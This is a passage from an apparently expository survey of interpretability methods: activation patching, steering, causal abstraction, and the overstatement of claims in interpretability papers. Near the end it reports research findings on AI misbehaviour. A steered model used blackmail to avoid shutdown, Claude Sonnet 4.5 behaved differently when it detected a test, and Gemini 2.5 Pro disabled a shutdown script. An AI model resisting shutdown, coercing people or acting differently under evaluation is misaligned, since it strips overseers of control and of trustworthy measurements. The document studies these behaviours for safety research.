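The patched activation (0, −1) lies outside the network's natural range, because b is 0 on every ordinary input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such departures are common. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from zero, although both coordinates came from natural activations. Grant, Han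 and colleagues found that three methods cause departures in real models: shifting activations by the average difference between two classes, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS.

Some departures are harmless. If the next weight matrix W satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to h doesn't change anything computed from Wh. A departure is also harmless if later layers respond only to the sign of a value and the patch changes only its size. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim being made, because a change that has no effect on the final output may still alter an intermediate layer, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

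Grant and colleagues describe two harmful kinds. In the first, the intervention activates a hidden pathway, meaning one that is silent on all natural activations. In their example, a network answers "A" if any of three neurons is active. The natural activations are:

- for class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate neuron 1 and neuron 2 respectively;
- for class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate nothing.

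Neuron 3 is active when h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ is positive, which never happens on these four activations. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers "A", but only because neuron 3 is active. Adding the same vector to the other class B activation also produces "A", but through neuron 1, which is a normal route. The output is the same in both cases, so it can't show that the first intervention worked through a hidden pathway.

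The second kind is a change in behaviour that appears only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, neuron 3 and a separate context value both contribute to a third answer, "C". With natural activations, the network answers "C" only if the context value exceeds 1.25. After the intervention, a value of 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tested only contexts with low values would miss this change.

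As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training that grows with the distance between the patched activation and the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a small synthetic network, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance measure from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions transferred better to classes left out of training.

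They do not claim that this removes hidden pathways, and they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. An average can also be a poor model of a natural activation. In their example, the average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates none of the three neurons, so the network would not answer "A".

### What steering shows

Adding the average difference between two classes, as in that example, is a common form of steering. Steering can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't use. In the example with (a, b), adding (0, −1) changes the output, although b carries no information on any ordinary run. Yet researchers sometimes treat successful steering as evidence of how a model represents a concept, as in *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images and text.

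Steering success is still relevant to representation, because it depends partly on how the model's natural activations are arranged. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the differences between individual pairs of examples point in a similar direction. Failed steering is weak evidence that a concept is absent. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes five kinds of facts in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B that appear to be present in a nonlinear form, which steering with an average difference would miss.

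In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic measured correlations as well as the effects of steering in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They derived vectors for 171 emotion words from stories about characters who felt those emotions. They then asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly had higher scores (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly had lower scores (r = −0.74). Steering with "blissful" while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by an average of 303. Across 35 vectors, the correlation between a vector's activation and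 the Elo scores predicted the effect of steering with that vector well (r = 0.85).

This is better evidence than steering alone, because a purely dormant direction would not vary between activities. But the diagonal in the (a, b) example would pass both tests. Its value differs between ordinary prompts because of a, and pushing along it changes the output because of b. The agreement across 35 vectors makes such a coincidence less plausible, but these are not 35 independent tests, since many of the vectors differ mainly in how positive or negative the emotion is. The steering was also strong, at half the average length of the model's activations. The results show that the vectors can control stated preferences, and that related activity probably shapes those preferences on ordinary runs.

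A second Anthropic report, by Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, gives a clearer case of one claim holding without the other. Its early results concern features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. Two features related to "green" were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature did matter when the question asked for the colour's numerical code.

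They also tested a scenario in which an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. When the researchers steered the model by adding a feature related to desperation, it resorted to blackmail. None of the similar-looking features had this effect. They infer that the feature plays a causal role in behaviour motivated by desperation. The experiment shows auditors one way to make the model blackmail someone. But the model generally refused without steering, so those runs contain little or no blackmail that the feature could have caused. Suppressing the feature in runs where a model resorts to blackmail without steering would test whether it plays that causal role.

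### Checks

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, use the term "pathway exclusivity" for the assumption that a patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits. None of the ten well-known interpretability papers they examined had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. Several checks can help test whether pathway exclusivity holds.

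**Patching the full component** helps check whether a direction's effect is misleading. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the whole component has none, the direction probably uses a dormant route. This comparison can mislead if the component contains real signals that cancel, and it depends on where the researcher draws the component's boundary. In the toy network with three hidden values, patching all three gives an output of 5, the same as patching the misleading diagonal, because the third value carries the real signal. Patching only the first two leaves the output at 1, which shows that the diagonal's effect is misleading. Even a full patch can create an unusual state when the rest of the network still reflects the other prompt. In Pythia-410M, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the whole state at two words of a review and got about 120% of the effect of changing the entire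 input.

In steering experiments, random vectors of the same length as the steering vector show whether any push of that size would change the behaviour. This comparison is too weak a test for a direction found by optimisation. The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the whole effect, so a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions has on average about 1/768 of it, and a misleading direction will easily exceed that. It is more informative to run the same search where there should be nothing to find, as Makelov and colleagues did with random weights.

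The researcher can record ordinary runs and check whether the part of the direction that later layers respond to varies with the concept. In the example with (a, b), that part is b, which never varies. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues measured the MLP's output along the direction that most affects the Name Movers' attention. On ordinary runs, this output differed only slightly between the two name orders. After the patch, the difference was large and had the opposite sign.

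**The place and method of intervention both matter.** Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream because every update to a token position has to pass through it, so no earlier component can bypass a patch there. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice. It looks for parts of the activation that vary as independently of one another as possible, rather than choosing directions by their effect on the output, so that combining parts from two prompts is less likely to produce an activation outside the natural range.

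## From measured effects to a mechanism

Measuring the effect of every component gives a researcher a list of numbers. The goal is usually a mechanism, an account of what each component computes and how the components combine, which predicts the results of untried interventions. A researcher can measure every effect correctly and still fail to find the mechanism.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

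*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tried this step on a machine that engineers already understood. Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". Then they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started.

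Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped some games but not others. A few were necessary for only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might mistake one of them for a transistor dedicated to Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". Transistors make up simple circuits such as adders, and none is specialised for a game. Knowing that one game fails without a particular transistor therefore tells us little about what that transistor does, or which other games would fail. An electrical engineering student learns that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and has an arithmetic unit operate on numbers held in registers. The arithmetic unit is made of adders, the adders of logic gates, and the gates of transistors.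 The list of removals includes none of this, although it is complete and free of measurement error.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that removing transistors from its simulated chip would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Researchers who study language models similarly pick a narrow task and a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. The measured effects then concern one behaviour, but they still don't show how the parts combine.

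Jonas and Kording also caution against generalising from processors to brains, but most of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor, it is deterministic, and the experimenters could change anything in it. They had the same perfect access to the chip that researchers have to a neural network, and their analyses still did not explain how the chip processes information.

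### Two mechanisms that single patches cannot tell apart

Part of the difficulty is that different mechanisms can produce the same list of effects. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out when this happens. In a simple case of their argument, site A feeds site B, and B copies A, so b = a. On the clean prompt both are 0. Two accounts of the output are

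y = b and y = b + a(b − a).

| Intervention | State (a, b) | y = b | y = b + a(b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 and let B recompute | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 1 and hold B at 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | −1 |

B copies whatever value the researcher gives A, so b − a is 0 and the extra term is 0. When the researcher patches B instead, a is still 0, so the extra term is again 0. More prompts and replacement values won't reveal the extra term as long as the researcher patches one site at a time and lets the rest recompute.

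Holding B fixed while changing A separates these two accounts. But a researcher who always holds the other site fixed reaches only states where a or b is 0, and so cannot distinguish y = b from y = b + ab. Even a researcher who uses both designs cannot distinguish y = b from y = b + ab(b − a). These last two differ at states such as (a, b) = (1, 2), where they give 2 and 4.

Suppose a researcher allows the mechanism to be any polynomial of degree 3 or less in the values of the sites. With two sites, such a polynomial has 10 coefficients, so the candidates form a 10-dimensional space. Patching one site moves the state along a line, and on a line a cubic has only 4 coefficients. The two lines share the clean state, so together they fix 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 of the 10 dimensions. Single-site patches cannot determine the remaining 3, or 30.0%. With five sites, they fix 16 of 56 dimensions and miss 71.4%.

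These figures assume that each site is a linear function of the one before it. Kadu and colleagues prove that exact blindness is rarer when the connection is more complicated. If the connection includes the rescaling step that transformers use, only interactions of degree 5 or more can go completely undetected. If the connection is a softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, no polynomial interaction can go completely undetected.

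In real models, the practical problem is weak evidence. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, each run covering a pair of attention layers. Single patches could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic accounts, but the researchers could use the connection between the two sites to specify an interaction that single patches would barely detect. In 171 of the 185 runs, the interaction's mean square was more than ten times larger on the states reached by patching both sites at once. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, and it measures how visible such an interaction would be if the network had one, not whether the network has one.

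### Does a head's effect carry over?

To look for a real interaction, Kadu and colleagues went back to the task with Mary and John. They asked whether a Name Mover's measured effect stays the same after an S-Inhibition Head changes. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when the S-Inhibition Head outputs u and the Name Mover outputs v, and write 0 for each head's clean output. The change in the Name Mover's effect is

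T(u, v) = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).

Of the two accounts in the table, y = b gives T(1, 1) = 0 and y = b + a(b − a) gives T(1, 1) = 1. The formula resembles the one for the interaction between two components, but here the Name Mover keeps its clean output instead of recomputing it when only the S-Inhibition Head changes.

In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition Head altered the Name Mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, as a root mean square over the tested states. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts from eight templates stayed within both limits for a small change in every template, although the researchers had chosen those limits after seeing the first results. The effect could change more in single states, and the largest change within a run had a median of 17.4%.

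The test misses the main way S-Inhibition Heads work, which is by redirecting the Name Movers' attention, because forcing a Name Mover's output blocks that effect. Kadu and colleagues found that the two outputs' contributions are nearly additive once both outputs are given. They did not test how one head changes what the other writes. They also could not tell whether the change was larger than for heads with no known role in the task, since most of those measurements were too close to numerical noise.

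Single patches would not have predicted even this modest result. When the researchers fitted a cubic polynomial to the single-patch data and used it to predict T, the median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero every time. They had to run the missing combinations to find T, which takes two extra runs per tested state.

### Testing a hypothesis about paths

In stronger experiments, researchers state a hypothesis about the whole computation and try to refute it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to trace their circuit, measures path-specific effects in a network. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to hypotheses about any set of paths. A hypothesis lists the paths that matter for a behaviour. To test it, the experimenter runs the network with the original input on those paths and a different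 input on all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same.

Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to a residual stream:

y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x occurs four times, once for each path to the output. Suppose a researcher believes that the second layer ignores what the first one wrote. The test changes only the x on that path to another input, x′:

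y′ = f₁(f₀(x′) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

If the hypothesis is correct, y′ equals y. For a hypothesis that is only roughly right, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report the proportion explained, which is 1 minus the average change in the output divided by the average change when none of the paths under study receives the original input.

They applied this to induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern, in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it. An induction head in the second layer then attends to the token whose mark matches the current token, and copies that token. The paths in this account explained 28.2% of what the model's two induction heads contribute. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to the token they are reading from raised the figure to 48.6%. The route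 in the standard account is therefore real, but it explains less than half of the effect in this model.

Path patching can reveal a gap in a hypothesis and help a researcher fill it, but it cannot supply the mechanism, because localisation, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define it, leaves out what the parts compute. For example, y = b and y = b + ab use the same path from B to the output, and a list of paths does not show whether B's value is added or multiplied there. The score also applies to only one dataset, and a good average can hide large errors on particular inputs. A hypothesis that includes every path as important always scores 100%, so a high score means little unless the hypothesis includes few paths.

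### Testing a hypothesis about content

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests claims about what information each part carries. Suppose the hypothesis is that a head's output encodes only whether a name has occurred before. The output should then be interchangeable between any two prompts that match in this respect, however much they differ otherwise. The experimenter makes such swaps at random wherever in the network the hypothesis allows them, and checks whether the model still performs as well.

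This catches hypotheses that leave out something the network uses. It is much worse at catching hypotheses that include too much, since a hypothesis that treats every detail of the prompt as important allows no swaps and so passes. An average change in performance can also hide failures, since improvements on some prompts can cancel out damage on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' main measure avoids this cancellation by averaging the size of the change on each input.

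Interchange interventions start from a complete algorithm. For the task with Mary and John, an algorithm might compute a variable R, the repeated name, and then output the other name. On "Mary and John … John", R is "John" and the algorithm outputs "Mary". If we replace R with its value from a prompt that repeats "Mary", the algorithm outputs "John". The researcher hypothesises which part of the network holds R, copies that part's activation from the second prompt into a run on the first, and checks whether the network now ranks "John" above "Mary". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

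Causal abstraction is the theory behind this test, and Geiger and colleagues gave a full account of it in 2025. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if a map τ translates network states into algorithm states so that

τ(network state after ω(I)) = algorithm state after I

for every allowed intervention I on the algorithm, where ω(I) is the matching intervention on the network. In other words, it makes no difference whether one intervenes and then translates, or translates and then intervenes. The researcher can swap several variables at once, with values from different prompts, so the test can reach joint states like (1, 0) in the table. There it would reject y = b as an account of a network that computes y = b + a(b − a).

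The score still depends on the choice of swaps. Asiaee describes tests that include each variable in a swap with probability p, and points out that fidelity at p = 0.1, where most swaps are mild, is a different claim from fidelity at p = 0.5. A perfect score establishes that the algorithm fits the network under the chosen translation, but another algorithm might fit equally well.

### One small network, 45,000 explanations

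In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked how many explanations can pass such tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for the researchers to enumerate candidate explanations.

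They first searched for circuits by deleting everything outside a candidate and checking whether the candidate alone still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates consistent with the activations, and found 535.8 per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match an algorithm's gates to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and both algorithms had perfect matches.

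These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because adding a harmless connection to a circuit makes it count as a new one. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so the tests have few cases for telling explanations apart. Consistent with this, networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network they trained had exactly one such reading.

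The experiments do not settle how bad the problem is in language models, which are far larger than these networks and perform many more tasks. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why. They also doubt that preferring simpler explanations would solve it, since it seems arbitrary to dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more neuron.

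### When the translation does the work

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* kept the translation between neurons and variables simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers allow any translation, some translation will match any network to any algorithm, so the test no longer rules anything out. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs always produce different activations.

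That assumption matters because, if every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can recover the input from the activation and compute the algorithm's variables itself. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map has done. A large probe can go wrong in the same way, by learning a labelling that the model does not use.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on the task with the two names. They trained nonlinear maps to align randomly initialised language models with an algorithm for the task, and the maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Maps for the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task, also reached 100%.

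Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear maps, as in distributed alignment search, but they then assume that the network stores its variables along linear directions. If it stores one in another form, they will wrongly reject a correct algorithm. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. They do find that the map needed for a perfect score gets simpler as a Pythia model trains, which suggests a partial check. Researchers could test whether an algorithm fits the trained network with a simpler map than it needs for an untrained one, much as control tasks compare a probe's accuracy on real and random labels.

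Another response is to claim less. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers describe the whole class of explanations that their experiments cannot distinguish, and assert only what those explanations have in common. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, the accounts y = b and y = b + a(b − a) belong to the same class for a researcher who patches one site at a time, but patching both sites together separates them.

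### How papers word their claims

Papers often claim more than this. In the pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, the wording of 53.5% of claims could suggest more than the evidence supported. Usually, a paper described an activation patching result with words such as "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit". The rate was highest in papers on circuit discovery, at 64% of claims on average. It was almost the same in abstracts as in the rest of the text, so the brevity of abstracts does not explain the problem.

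The figure depends heavily on how ordinary words are read. The coding scheme counts "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit exists, though the phrase may mean only the circuit that was found, and it treats "may encode" the same as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues excused claims whose only fault was conventional phrasing, the rate fell to 47%. They did not choose the papers at random, and language models did the coding, with some human checking. Seven models agreed only moderately on how strong each claim was, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Joshi and colleagues say that the figure describes wording and is not evidence that the findings are wrong.

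Lin and Liu checked whether papers state the assumptions that would justify a causal conclusion. They found that papers often treat a good score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, as enough to justify that conclusion. But a circuit could score well on faithfulness because the patch itself activated a dormant route. After a first audit of ten papers, they had two coders independently label 30 papers. No paper had a section on its assumptions, and 19 to 26 of them, depending on how the coders' disagreements are resolved, reported a score instead of stating their assumptions.

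This second audit is weak evidence because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which can't show whether the main text lacks a section. The coders also agreed poorly. Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance, ranged from 0.26 to 0.56 and was lowest for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. The smaller audit did search the main texts, but one person coded it and chose well-known papers. The two audits suggest that the habit is common, but they don't establish how common.

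Lin and Liu propose a rule borrowed from economics, where researchers routinely state the assumptions behind a causal estimate and expect critics to challenge them. Under this rule, researchers writing about a circuit would state whether their claim is causal, list the assumptions it depends on, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if one were false.

### Are useful predictions enough?

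Neel Nanda, who co-wrote several of the patching studies described earlier, and his colleagues describe a different standard in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They now judge their work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on current models that resemble the problems they expect with future ones. Their team had given up near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal, partly because progress had disappointed them. One obstacle they list is self-repair, which prevents them from getting clean information from causal interventions.

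The Google DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behaviour, the rate was 0%, but the model had become good at detecting when it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activations related to this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers understood very little of the model's internals, and the Google DeepMind team takes this as proof that partial understanding can be enough.

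The team asks researchers who aim for understanding to demonstrate it with predictions that could fail. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. These predictions don't have to involve the network's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction to put first. When they added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

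Joshi and colleagues accept that methods can work without a unique explanation. But they argue that success on a proxy task is weak evidence of success on the real goal unless it rules out explanations that would also pass the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite methods that worked until conditions changed, such as edits to facts that reverted when someone rephrased the question. They think researchers who state what the evidence has and has not ruled out can tell in advance which changes to worry about.

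The Google DeepMind team concedes much of this. It warns that a lie detector might do well on a benchmark by catching only models that write "I should lie now", and it tells researchers to keep asking how their proxy could diverge from the goal and to test on different data. The two groups still disagree about what to do first. The pragmatic approach is to build something, test it under new conditions and repair it when it fails. Joshi and colleagues want the assumptions written down beforehand, because in some uses of AI the first failure may do too much harm.

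Others object that the pragmatic approach sets too modest a goal for science. One reader commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Newton and Darwin could never have justified their work by a payoff within ten years. The team answers that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but that too many already do. Neither side has evidence that would settle how to divide researchers between the two kinds of work.

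For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the choice between explanations has practical consequences. The 8% rate of harmful behaviour could mean that the model behaves harmfully about that often when it does not classify the situation as a test, or that subtracting the direction disturbed the model and caused some of the harmful behaviour. Both explanations fit the result, but 8% is a fair estimate of what users would encounter only if the first is correct. The Google DeepMind team calls side effects of the intervention a core difficulty in this kind of work. Subtracting unrelated directions at the same strength would help distinguish the two explanations.
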